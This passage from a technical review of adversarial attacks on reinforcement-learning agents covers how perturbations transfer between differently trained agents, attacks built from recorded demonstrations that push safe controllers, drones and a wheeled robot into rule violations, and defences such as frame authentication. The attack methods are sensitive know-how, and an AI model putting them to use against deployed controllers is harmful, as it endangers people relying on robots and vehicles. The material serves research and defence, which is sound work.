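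A fair noise baseline matches the attack's size in the relevant norm and perturbs the same frames, starting at the same step of the episode. For an L∞ attack, random changes of exactly ±ε are a fairer control than uniform noise. The comparison needs several perturbation budgets, including some at which noise does little harm, because noise and a crafted perturbation can look equally effective once both ruin the score. If the victims were trained on noise, the report should state the range of that noise and include ordinary victims for comparison. Results on the hardened victims show whether the proxy learned something, but ordinary victims are needed to show whether an attacker would gain by using it.

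An attack can fail because perturbations crafted on the proxy don't transfer to the victim, or because they transfer but cause only harmless mistakes. Reward alone can't distinguish these cases, but counting how often the perturbations change the victim's action can. Running the same attack on the victim's own network, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows whether a better proxy would have helped.

The number of episodes should depend on the size of the gap to be detected. On Walker2d, with standard deviations near 1,000, it would take about 380 episodes per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 221 at the 5% significance level. Starting the noise and attack runs from the same random seeds would remove some of the variation from the starting state. The test should also cover several independently trained agents, with a new proxy for each, because running more episodes can't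 make up for having only one victim.

The report should state what the attacker recorded and knew, and how the tester chose the proxy, the budget and any other settings. If the tester tried 30 proxies on the victim and picked the most damaging, the result is a useful worst case but doesn't measure a snooping attack.

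## When the stand-in and the victim were trained by different methods

A proxy and its victim can differ in training algorithm, objective or task, and published tests of transfer often vary more than one of these at once. Two agents may learn the same game with different algorithms, such as DQN and PPO. Two models may train on the same game with different objectives, such as choosing moves and predicting the next frame. The proxy and victim may also learn different tasks, such as two unrelated Atari games.

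A snooper's proxy always has a different objective from the victim, since it learns to match labels taken from recordings while the victim learned to collect reward. This difference is smallest for an imitator, which at least has the same kind of output as the victim's policy. The victim's algorithm matters less directly. The snooper has no environment in which to train its own agent, so it builds its proxy the same way whether the victim was trained with DQN or PPO. The tasks differ only if the attacker's model or recordings come from another system.

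### Another training run, another algorithm

In the classic test of attacks across training algorithms, Huang and colleagues trained agents on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command with DQN and two methods that learn a policy directly, A3C and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO). For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They computed fast-gradient perturbations on one agent, the surrogate, applied them to another, the victim, and averaged the victim's score over ten episodes for each pairing.

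Attacks did the most damage with full access to the victim, less when the perturbations came from another agent trained with the same algorithm, and least when that agent was trained with a different one. In most games, even this last kind of attack lowered scores significantly, especially at larger perturbation budgets. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences.

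The L1 attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, was an exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, it did nearly as much damage when the stand-in and the victim were trained by different algorithms as it did with full access to the victim. This is likely because such an attack can draw a false object, like the fake ball in Pong, and any agent that tracks the ball may be fooled by it. The effect of a faint change spread over thousands of pixels probably depends more on the weights of a particular network.

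Sharing the architecture and preprocessing isolates the effect of the training algorithm better than a real attack would, but probably overstates the attacker's success. DQN agents were also easier to harm than the others when the attacker had full access, particularly under L∞ perturbations, so a high score for transfer to a DQN victim may partly reflect the victim's fragility. Dividing the damage by the damage a full-access attack does to the same victim would correct for this. The curves also lack a random-noise baseline.

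The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in strategy games. Attacks designed for DQN stayed effective against A2C and PPO agents, while those designed for A2C also transferred but needed more frequent perturbations.

### Another objective

Inkawhich and colleagues showed that attacks can also transfer when the proxy and the victim are trained for different objectives, not just with different algorithms. The same kinds of proxy fooled both DQN and PPO victims. The psychic is the most striking case because its task is the furthest from choosing moves. They conclude that an attacker can succeed without knowing what the victim is trying to do, as long as the two tasks are related closely enough to produce similarly shaped gradients.

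The paper illustrates this with perturbations for a single Pong frame. Under the L2 norm, the imitator's and assessor's perturbations looked much like the surrogate agent's. The psychic's also highlighted the ball and paddles, but less sharply. The similarity is suggestive, but one frame can't show how often the shapes agree.

The experiment does not show whether changing the objective or changing the algorithm weakens the attack more. The surrogate agent used the victim's algorithm, so the team did not test a DQN surrogate against a PPO victim. They also did not report training a proxy on a DQN agent's play and using it against a PPO agent.

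The choice of objective can misdirect an attack even when the attacker has the victim's exact weights. *Off the Rails* (2026) compared two full-access attacks on driving planners, networks that turn camera images into a path for a car. The first attack maximised the planner's training loss, and the second pushed the path towards collisions, road edges and sudden braking. Both used the same budget and number of steps. On two driving logs, the gradient of the training loss had average cosines of −0.02 and −0.07 with a reference gradient for causing collisions, which means they were nearly at right angles. The second attack had cosines of 0.35 and 0.50. It lowered one planner's driving score by 60%, compared with 34% for the first.

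That 34% is still substantial, so a gradient can fail to cause one kind of harm and still cause another. A closer copy of the victim would not make up for a badly chosen loss, as on some of the simulated robots.

Value gradients did transfer well in a recent test on agents that learn an internal model of their environment. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four agents from the Dreamer family, which train partly on imagined futures, on a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. They computed perturbations on one agent with five objectives and applied them to the other three. Lowering the predicted value and making the policy more random transferred best. Disrupting the agreement between the internal model's predictions and its observations transferred worst.

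The set-up favoured value attacks, which may explain why this result differs from the weak results for assessors. In a Dreamer agent, the policy and the value function use the same internal features, so a change that corrupts the value estimate is likely to disturb the policy too. An assessor does not share features with the victim's policy.

The team measured damage as one minus the normalised area under the curve of score against budget. Perturbations from the best source agent caused damage of about 0.76, and those from the worst about 0.55. The baseline for both figures is above zero because the measure counts any shortfall from a perfect score as damage. In the main tests on ten tasks of this type, random noise alone produced values between 0.18 and 0.40.

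The snooper may even benefit when the stand-in was trained by supervised learning and the victim by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) trained image classifiers by both methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Perturbations from the supervised models cut accuracy below 10% in most cases, whichever method had trained the target. Perturbations from the reinforcement-learning models left every target's accuracy above 40%. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning making harmful directions harder to find by following gradients, without removing them.

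A snooper trains its proxy by supervised learning, while the victim is trained by reinforcement learning. Attacks transferred well in this direction between the classifiers. If the same asymmetry holds for agents, it could help explain how imitators matched surrogate agents on Atari despite having less access. But the link to game-playing agents is speculative, because these classifiers gave one answer per picture and never had to act on the consequences.

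### Changing an action several steps later

Zhao and colleagues tested attacks across algorithms without using a surrogate agent. They trained the ten-action version of their sequence model on the play of DQN agents, then used it for time-bomb attacks on A2C and Rainbow agents in Pong and Space Invaders. These attacks alter one frame to change a later action. The team's example is an attacker who wants a truck of explosive fuel to crash in five seconds, leaving time to get away.

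To attack the action n steps ahead, the attacker computes the perturbation from the model's prediction for that step and adds it to the current frame. Every later frame arrives clean. The altered frame can make the victim choose a different move at once, which leads the game down another path, and by step n the victim is in a different state and may act differently. At a budget of 0.3 per pixel, averaged over 20 runs, the attack had these results:

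| Comparison | Higher success rate | Zhao and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A2C or Rainbow victim | A2C | Rainbow is a more complex algorithm |
| Space Invaders or Pong | Space Invaders | Pong has harder game physics |

The team plotted success rate against delay length and found that the results varied by game and victim. They drew no general conclusion about whether longer delays make success less likely. With budgets above 0.7, the success rate was above 70% for all agents and games.

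Attacks based on a model of DQN play worked better on A2C than on Rainbow, even though Rainbow builds on DQN. This suggests that the victim's own sensitivity mattered more than its similarity to the recorded agent. A random-noise attack on both victims would show whether A2C was simply easier to disturb.

Chance could account for much of the 70% figure. Suppose the diverted victim's later action is unrelated to the one it would have taken. The two actions would differ 83% of the time if the victim used six actions equally often, and 70% of the time if it used one action half the time and the other five 10% each. Budgets of this size also leave little of the picture intact. A change of 0.3 is 77 steps on a 255-step grey scale, and a change of 0.7 can turn a mid-grey pixel fully black or white.

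Success at short delays is also hard to interpret. If the victim stacks its last four frames, the altered frame stays in its input for three more decisions, even though every new frame is clean. That frame alone could explain success at those delays, without any change of path.

The experiment shows that a model of one agent's play can be used to disturb agents trained in other ways, but not that the attacker controls what happens at the chosen moment. For a different kind of attack, Fan and colleagues also found that recordings of one policy can be used against another trained for the same task.

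### One direction for every frame

If perturbations still work after a change of algorithm, the games may be part of the reason, along with the networks. Korkmaz (2022) tested this idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, using Atari agents trained with double DQN (DDQN), a variant of DQN that overestimates action values less. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of an environment.

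Korkmaz took a random frame from one episode and computed the smallest change that would alter the agent's action. Korkmaz then scaled this change to a fixed L2 length and added the same scaled change to every frame of a different episode. For each game, the length was small enough that Gaussian noise of the same length did almost no harm. If the change ruins the score, the harm must therefore come from its direction rather than its length.

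The damage is measured as an impact:

impact = (clean score − score under attack) / (clean score − worst score)

The worst score is what the agent gets by picking the action it rates lowest in every state. An impact of 0 means the attack did no damage, and 1 means it reduced the agent to that worst score. Suppose a Pong agent wins by 21 points undisturbed and loses by 21 at worst, a range of 42. An impact of 0.659 then lowers its score by 27.7 points, turning the win into a loss by 6.7. Korkmaz describes an impact of 0.659 as a 65.9% drop in performance, which is correct as a percentage of that range but not of the raw score.

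In the test most relevant to training methods, Korkmaz computed directions on ordinary DDQN agents and applied them to agents given adversarial training, which is meant to make them resist perturbations. The table gives average impacts over ten episodes, with standard errors.

| Game played by the victim | Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
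| RoadRunner | 0.023 ± 0.058 | 0.397 ± 0.024 | 0.546 ± 0.014 |
| Pong | 0.019 ± 0.007 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.659 ± 0.069 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 ± 0.012 | 0.758 ± 0.042 | 0.241 ± 0.009 |

Every direction did far more damage than noise. In the last column, the directions used against RoadRunner and Pong came from CrazyClimber, a game about climbing a building. On RoadRunner, the CrazyClimber direction did more damage than one from RoadRunner itself.

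This is strong evidence that adversarial training did not remove the weaknesses of ordinary agents. It is weaker evidence about algorithms in general, because both kinds of agent learned action values with DDQN. The directions also came from the network of an agent trained in a game, and a snooper doesn't have such a network, so the result supports the mechanism that snooping relies on but does not test a snooping attack.

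### Are the features shared?

Korkmaz explains the result with non-robust features, an idea from research on image classifiers. These are input patterns that help a model make good decisions, but that a tiny change can create or erase. Because the patterns are useful, training does not discourage models from relying on them. If the games contain such patterns, agents trained by different methods will tend to learn them, and one perturbation can mislead all of the agents.

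A linear policy shows why one direction can work on many frames. Suppose each action a has a list of weights, wₐ, and the agent picks the action with the highest score, wₐ · s, where s is the input. Moving the input a distance ε along the weights of some action b raises b's score by ε‖w_b‖, whatever s is. If the other actions' weights point elsewhere, their scores rise less. With a large enough ε, the agent then always picks b, and it performs very badly if b is often a bad move.

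A step in a random direction has almost no effect on such a policy. Suppose there are 28,224 inputs, the weight lists all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the best action leads b by 0.5. A step just over 0.5 long along w_b flips the choice. A random step of the same length typically changes the gap by about 0.004, less than 1% of the change needed.

The agents' behaviour is partly consistent with this. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions shifted to the same move, but in TimePilot the most common shift accounted for only 19%. In JamesBond, a perturbation in one fixed direction had an impact of 0.61, compared with 0.10 when the perturbation was recomputed for every frame. The fixed direction kept pushing the agent towards one action that stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles, while the recomputed perturbations pushed it towards a different action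 each time. An attacker with a good fixed direction would also not need to compute perturbations while the victim is running.

Transfer between games depended heavily on how Korkmaz computed the direction. The Carlini–Wagner method searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the action. The elastic-net method adds an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels. The next table gives both methods' impacts on ordinary DDQN agents.

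| Game attacked | Gaussian noise | Elastic net, same game | Elastic net, other game | Carlini–Wagner, same game | Carlini–Wagner, other game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
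| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Directions from another game did serious damage in all six games with the elastic net, but with Carlini–Wagner they did no more damage than noise in three of them. The advantage of the elastic net's more concentrated changes matches what Huang and colleagues found with their L1 attack. Because the damage depends on the attack method, the claim that games share features seems less general than Korkmaz's conclusion suggests.

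Similar inputs and network architectures could also explain transfer between games. RoadRunner and CrazyClimber have few objects in common, but their agents process small grey images with similar convolutional networks, which may be sensitive to certain spatial patterns whatever they have learned. As with proxies, a direction computed from an untrained network would be a better control for this than Gaussian noise. Korkmaz varied the architecture in Pong and found that directions from one DDQN design had an impact of 1.0 on all four designs tested, but these designs were closely related.

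Whichever explanation is right, it has different implications for different proxies. An imitator should learn the fragile patterns that help to predict the victim's actions, and the victim probably uses many of these. An assessor will learn them only if they also help to predict rewards, and a psychic only if they help to predict frames. If directions from unrelated games worked reliably, an attacker could compute one on a public game without eavesdropping on the victim.

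### Robots with different losses and different eyes

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent test of transfer between training methods. The team attacked robot-arm policies that learned from human demonstrations through camera images. The five training methods had quite different losses but shared one type of image encoder, the part of a network that turns pixels into features. For each policy, the team computed a single perturbation of at most 16/256 per pixel and applied it to every frame.

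The table covers three of the methods. Vanilla cloning predicts the demonstrated action directly, a diffusion policy starts from random actions and refines them in steps, and VQ-BeT predicts coded chunks of movement. The figures are the victims' success rates at putting a can in a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square). When the source and victim use the same method, they are still separately trained policies.

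| Source of perturbation | Can: vanilla | Can: diffusion | Can: VQ-BeT | Square: vanilla | Square: diffusion | Square: VQ-BeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | 72% | 99% | 93% | 64% | 96% | 68% |
| vanilla cloning | 2% | 31% | 91% | 7% | 93% | 47% |
| diffusion policy | 1% | 0% | 50% | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| VQ-BeT | 46% | 50% | 30% | 43% | 87% | 10% |

Attacks often transferred well between training methods, but their strength depended heavily on the direction. Perturbations from diffusion policies ruined vanilla policies at least as thoroughly as perturbations from other vanilla policies did. On Square, perturbations from vanilla policies harmed diffusion policies barely more than noise did. A tester who tried only one direction could conclude that the training method hardly matters or that it blocks the attack, depending on which direction they tried.

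On an easier task, lifting a cube, most perturbations had little effect, even between policies trained by the same method. Diffusion policies still succeeded 97% of the time against perturbations from other diffusion policies. Transfer between methods can therefore fail for reasons other than the difference in method, so any such test needs a same-method comparison. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether transfer comes from shared visual features, similar architectures, similar losses or similar behaviour.

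Work on larger robot models suggests that attacks may transfer between models because their visual features are related. These vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a strong linear relationship between the visual features of the model used to design an attack and those of its targets. A patch that shifts the first model's features should therefore shift the targets' features in a corresponding way.

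*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports that an attack weakens as the stand-in has less in common with the victim. The attacker designs a patch on a model that interprets images and text, then uses it against OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. When the stand-in was OpenVLA's direct ancestor, the robot completed 33% to 41% of tasks under three versions of the attack. It completed 44% to 45% when the stand-in had the same language component but a different visual encoder. When neither component matched, the patch was little more effective than a random one.

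These attacks worked even though the ancestor and the robot model had different objectives, and they failed mainly when the architecture changed as well. But OpenVLA is descended from that ancestor, so the two are much more closely related than a snooper's proxy and its victim. In the Atari experiments, proxies and victims were all small convolutional networks that received identically preprocessed frames. To find out how much of the reported transfer depends on that similarity, an evaluator could train one imitator with a very different visual architecture on the same recordings.

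## Causing safety violations from recorded demonstrations

The attacks described so far aim to reduce the victim's reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts how often the agent breaks a rule such as a speed limit. Training maximises reward while trying to keep the expected cost below a threshold. An attacker can try to raise the cost instead. Fan and colleagues did this after recording only 20 episodes of each victim behaving safely.

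### What the attacker has

The recordings contain the victim's observations and actions but not its rewards, so they match access level SA. The attacker does not query the victim. Unlike a snooper, however, the attacker can train an agent in an environment that matches the victim's task, using the task's reward.

The attack uses far less recorded data than the Atari experiments. In four of the five simulated tasks, the 20 episodes contain 6,000 steps, about 1/900 of the 5.3 million that the snooping paper's settings imply. Much of the difference is probably due to the inputs, since these controllers read lists of numbers rather than pixels. The attacker can also generate unlimited additional data in the matched environment, which makes up for some of what the recordings lack.

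### Three models and one gradient

The attacker must work out what the victim is avoiding without seeing the rule. Fan and colleagues use inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers a rule by comparing a careful agent with a less careful one. Suppose a car could earn more reward by driving faster but never does. An agent that only maximizes reward will speed, and the difference between the two suggests a speed limit.

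The attacker alternates between two steps. The first is to train a learner in the matched environment to earn reward while keeping its estimated cost no higher than the victim's. The second is to adjust the cost estimate so that it is high in states the learners visit and low in states the victim visits. This produces a surrogate policy π_L (the trained learner) and a constraint score ψ. The score can be wrong because the victim may avoid some states out of habit rather than for safety.

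The attacker also trains a dynamics model, f, on the recordings. It predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The attack then combines the three models and searches for the change δ that solves

maximise ψ( f( s, π_L(s + δ) ) ), with no entry of δ larger than ε

In this formula, s is the true state. The surrogate policy sees the altered observation s + δ and picks an action, the dynamics model predicts where that action leads from the true state, and the constraint score rates the result. Every model is differentiable, so the attacker can apply the chain rule:

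dψ/dδ = (dψ/ds′) · (ds′/da) · (da/dδ)

Here s′ is the predicted next state and a is the surrogate's action. The factors show which changes to the next state look unsafe, which changes to the action would cause them, and which changes to the observation would produce those changes in action. The attacker takes 25 steps of 0.05ε in the direction of the gradient's sign and clips the perturbation to the budget ε, which 20 steps in the same direction would use up.

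This design scores the state that the victim's action is likely to cause. It therefore avoids a weakness of the assessor, whose gradient makes the observation look bad whether or not the victim's action changes. Fan and colleagues' earlier version of the paper, *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, is less consistent about this. Its pseudocode starts the dynamics model from the altered observation, and a theorem meant to show that the attack causes real violations also evaluates the rule at the altered observation rather than the robot's true state. Anyone reproducing the attack should start the prediction from the true state.

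### Costs in five simulated tasks

Four of the tasks use a simulated car or drone. An episode's cost rises by 1 for each step beyond a side boundary in the Circle tasks, and for each step outside a corridor or above a speed limit in the Run tasks. These episodes last at most 300 steps, so the highest possible cost is 300. The fifth task uses MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where each step above 10 km/h adds 1 to the cost and an episode can last 1,001 steps. The table gives the average cost per episode over 50 episodes for each budget.

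| Task | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |

At the largest budget, the two Run victims broke a safety rule for the equivalent of 85% of a full episode. The attack caused higher safety cost than every random baseline in 12 of 15 conditions, with three budgets tested per task. One of those baselines randomly moved each number up or down by exactly ε, which makes it the fairer control for an L∞ attack. In 7 of the 15 conditions, including all three on MetaDrive, the attack also caused higher cost than two attacks that use the victim's own value estimates for cost and reward.

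The budgets are in raw observation units, so the same ε may be a large change to one measurement and a trivial change to another. The budgets also differ between tasks. For DroneCircle, the team showed results only for budgets up to 0.05, the range in which total cost rises with the budget.

### Where random noise did more damage

The attack did worse than noise on CarRun at the smallest budget and on DroneRun at the two smallest. Several tests at ε = 0.10 help explain the DroneRun failure. In one, Fan and colleagues retrained the constraint score after shuffling the labels marking whether each state came from the victim or the learner. The shuffled score has the same architecture and training schedule as the real one but no information about what the victim avoids. It resembles the untrained-proxy control that the Atari snooping tests lacked.

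| Perturbation at ε = 0.10 | CarCircle | CarRun | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| uniform noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| shuffled score, victim's gradients | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| real score, victim's gradients | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |
| real score, surrogate's gradients | 96.8 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 65.6 |

The last row shows the attack itself, averaged over 50 episodes. The other rows are averaged over 20 episodes, and any gradients they use come from the victim's network.

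On DroneRun, the constraint score evidently worked, because with the victim's gradients it caused about twice as much safety cost as noise. The problem was the surrogate, whose gradients did 96% as much damage as the victim's on CarCircle but only 25% as much on DroneRun. Noise was also unusually effective against this drone, and did more damage than the shuffled score even when the shuffled-score attack used the victim's network.

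At the smallest budget, the drone's average return fell from 1,137 to 829, while its cost rose only to 8.68. The perturbations changed how the drone flew, but mostly in ways that reduced its return without causing safety violations.

A simpler attack gives a rough idea of what someone without access to the environment could achieve. The team replaced the constraint score with measures of how far a state lies from the recorded ones, which need no learner. At ε = 0.10, the best of three measures gave costs of 62.6 on CarCircle, 32.3 on CarRun and 17.8 on DroneCircle. These costs were well above noise on CarCircle, slightly above it on DroneCircle and no better on CarRun. The estimate is rough because these attacks still used the surrogate trained in the environment. A snooper would have to use an imitator trained on the 20 episodes, which might be a better or worse copy of the victim.

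### Why reward can hold steady while safety collapses

On MetaDrive, the victim's average return was 256.5 without an attack and 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 at the three budgets. An operator watching only the return would probably notice nothing, even though the car went from almost never speeding to speeding on about 12 steps per episode.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain how this can happen in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the cost limit. A tempting policy must break the limit, since otherwise it would be the best safe policy. Speeding is an example in a task that rewards progress. An attack that pushes the victim's reward above that of the best safe policy has therefore made the victim unsafe.

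This suggests an attack that tries to raise the victim's reward. Liu and colleagues found that such an attack was strong, and hard to notice because the reward stayed high. They also found that standard attacks on reinforcement learning were not always effective at causing safety violations. However, the argument compares the attacked victim with the best safe policy. A real victim may earn less reward than that policy, so a small rise in its reward could be a harmless improvement.

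The DroneRun results show that lost reward can even rank attacks in the wrong order. As the attack budget grew, the victim's return rose from 829 to 964, while its safety cost rose from 8.68 to 256.14. The smallest budget therefore did the most harm as measured by lost reward, but by far the least as measured by safety.

Total cost can mislead too, because a crash ends the episode and no further cost accumulates. On DroneCircle, the average cost per step rose from 0.092 at ε = 0.01 to 0.264 at ε = 0.20, while the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. A drone that flies for 295 steps at the lower rate accumulates a cost of about 27, while one that crashes after 100 steps at the higher rate accumulates about 26, despite breaking the rule nearly three times as often. Early crashes are why total cost fell from 54.8 at ε = 0.05 to 43.2 at ε = 0.10.

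The MetaDrive cost also omits some unsafe behavior. It counts only speeding, while collisions and leaving the road end the episode without adding to the cost. A test of a safety attack should therefore report return, total cost, cost per step and the share of episodes that end early, and should count crashes separately if the cost omits them.

### Recordings of a different policy

The attacker may not need to record the victim. Fan and colleagues trained all three models on recordings of one policy, the donor, and attacked another, the target, that had learned the same task independently. They tested 11 donor–target pairs on the car and drone tasks at three budgets. Across these 33 conditions, attacks based on donor recordings caused a median of 1.03 times the cost of attacks based on the target's own recordings.

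Donor recordings did more damage than noise in 25 of the 33 conditions, while the target's own recordings did so in only 19 (58%). That 58% is lower than the rate for the four car and drone victims in the main test, where the attack did more damage than noise in 9 of 12 conditions (75%). The attack therefore seems less reliable across victims than the main test suggests.

Using a donor's recordings instead of the target's own helped most on CarRun, where a safe policy breaks the rules on only about one step in 2,000 and the constraint is hard to learn. For one pair of victims, the attack failed on both when it learned from the target's own recordings. Swapping the recordings raised the cost at ε = 0.10 from 4.9 to 102.4 for one victim and from 0.0 to 129.8 for the other. On CarCircle, changing the source of the recordings never moved the cost by more than 12.5. Fan and colleagues take this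 as a sign that the attack learns about safety in the task rather than one policy's behavior.

This is good evidence that policies for the same task share a weakness, but the matched environment may partly explain the result, since the learner always trains in it. One DroneRun pair also failed in one direction. The team did not test donors from a different task or from an environment with different physics. Keeping a controller's own traffic secret may not help an operator if recordings of a similar controller are available.

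### A trial on a mobile robot

The team also attacked a small wheeled robot driving on an indoor track. An encoder compressed each camera image to 128 numbers, and the victim used these with the measured speed and turning rate to choose throttle and steering. The attack altered these 130 numbers by up to 0.1 each, but did not alter the scene or the camera image.

An attacker would therefore need access to the perception software, between the encoder and the controller. Some changes to the encoded numbers may not correspond to any picture the camera could take, so the trial doesn't show that a sticker or projector could have the same effect. Someone who intercepted only the video would also need the encoder, or a good copy of it, to prepare this attack.

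Each run lasted up to 300 steps, and an operator ended it if the robot left the track. A step counted as a violation if the robot moved faster than 0.36 metres per second or turned too sharply. If the robot left the track, every remaining step also counted as a violation, so ending a run early raised its violation count.

| Perturbation at ε = 0.1 | Source of gradients | Off-track exits | Mean cost |
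|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| uniform noise | none | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| change the action as much as possible | surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| change the action probabilities as much as possible | surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| constraint attack | surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| raise the victim's estimate of future cost | victim | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| change the action as much as possible | victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
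| constraint attack | victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

The mean cost of 65.2% under attack mostly reflects how early the robot left the track. The median attacked run lasted 93 steps, and the remaining 207 steps of the segment would alone give a cost of 69%, even if the robot had broken no rule before leaving. The 9.0% cost without an attack partly reflects the turning limit, which the team set at a level that the undisturbed robot exceeded 5% of the time.

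Five segments is a small sample for noise, but if noise were as harmful as the constraint attack, the chance of seeing no exits in those five would be about 1 in 2,000. At twice the budget, noise also caused no exits in nine segments. The team did not alternate the attacks within a session, so changes in the battery, the lighting or the robot could have affected the pooled results. However, the constraint attack caused more cost than the two action-changing attacks in all four within-session comparisons.

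With the victim's gradients, the constraint attack and the attack that changes the action most were about equally damaging. Switching to the surrogate's gradients weakened the action-changing attack by 49 percentage points and the constraint attack by only 17. A good objective therefore seems to matter more when the gradients are approximate. The 17-point loss could be due to chance (p = 0.24), but with only five segments on one side of the comparison, the test could easily miss a real difference, so it doesn't show that the surrogate was as good as the victim's own network.

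The attack on the victim's estimate of future cost did worse than the constraint attack, even though it had greater access to the victim. Fan and colleagues found that the attack could barely change this estimate within the budget, and that following the estimate's gradient mainly reduced the throttle. This result is consistent with the weakness of assessors.

### Steering the victim towards a chosen behaviour

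*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) also describes an attack that uses demonstrations, but these demonstrations show what the attacker wants the victim to do. For example, the attacker might record a robot arm opening a window and then try to make an arm trained to close windows open one.

Like the strongest attack on the MuJoCo robots, this one trains an adversary, ν, which replaces each true state s with a false state ŝ within the budget. The victim acts on the false state, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the resulting behaviour from the demonstrations. The adversary earns more reward the more the victim's behaviour resembles them. The victim becomes part of the adversary's environment:

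p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

Here π is the victim's policy and p describes how the real environment responds to actions. The adversary's "action" is the false state ŝ, and p̂ gives the probability of each next state. An attacker who doesn't know π can sample from p̂ only by showing the victim a false state and observing the next state.

Yamabe and colleagues call the attack "no-box" when the attacker sees the victim's inputs but not its actions. However, each training run on false states still queries the victim, because the next state shows the effect of the hidden action. The attack therefore doesn't fit access level S, despite the similar description, and Fan and colleagues are right to class it as one that needs the victim during training.

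The main tests used ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 20 demonstration episodes and a perturbation budget of 0.3 on standardised observations, each consisting of 39 numbers. The table shows the share of 50 episodes in which the victim completed the attacker's task, for four of the tasks and on average. The second column shows results for an attack that uses the victim's network to push each action towards the one the attacker wants.

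| Attacker's task | Noise | Step-by-step attack, victim's network | Imitation attack, actions visible | Imitation attack, "no-box" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pull a handle | 0% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| close a window | 0% | 8% | 72% | 74% |
| lock a door | 0% | 4% | 50% | 42% |
| open a drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| average of all ten | 2% | 11% | 58% | 55% |

Hiding the actions made almost no difference. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the predictable physics of the tasks, which makes the next state nearly as informative as the action. The psychic also relies on states revealing the agent's actions. Four demonstration episodes worked about as well as 20, but a single episode did not.

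The attack did far better than the step-by-step attack, which had access to the victim's weights, because the adversary learned to sacrifice one step for a later gain. It could learn this only by practising on the victim. The team also chose the learning rates for the adversary and discriminator that gave the highest attack reward, which is another form of querying.

Some of the team's other tests again show why lost reward is a poor measure of harm. The team deliberately limited the training of simulated walking robots, as an engineer might limit a car's speed for safety, and the attacker tried to make them move as fast as fully trained ones. Under attack, the one-legged Hopper's reward rose from 1,405 to 3,198, which would look like an improvement if reward were the only measure.

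The method worked poorly on images. In a maze task, the attacker tried to raise the reward of a deliberately limited agent to 0.96, the level of a well-trained one. When the agent observed coordinates, the attack raised its reward from 0.44 to 0.94. When a similar agent observed colour pictures, an attack with a budget of 3/255 raised the reward only from 0.37 to 0.48, a gain within the variation between episodes. A rival attack that used the victim's weights reached 0.92 on the same pictures, so the budget was large enough and the trial-and-error search was again the obstacle.

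A snooper could try to train such an adversary without the victim, against an imitator inside a dynamics model learned from recordings. The errors of both models would add up over an episode, and the adversary might learn to exploit them instead of the victim's weaknesses. Neither team tested this version. Such a test would show how much of the attack's success depends on training against the real victim.

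## Reducing what an eavesdropper can achieve

A snooping attack requires signals to record, write access to the victim's observations, and a victim whose performance drops when those observations change slightly. Removing the write access stops the attack. The other defences only weaken it, and some also reduce the victim's performance on its task.

### Protecting the signals

Encryption stops an outsider from reading the video, and authentication stops them from changing it unnoticed. In a typical scheme, the camera uses a secret key to compute a short tag from each frame and its sequence number. The server repeats the calculation and rejects any frame whose tag doesn't match. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag for an altered frame, however good their proxy is, and the sequence number prevents them from replaying old frames.

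Encryption alone isn't enough to prevent tampering, because some ciphers let an attacker flip chosen bits in a message without being able to read it. On uncompressed video, this would scramble pixels roughly at random, and random noise is enough to make ordinary Atari agents play badly.

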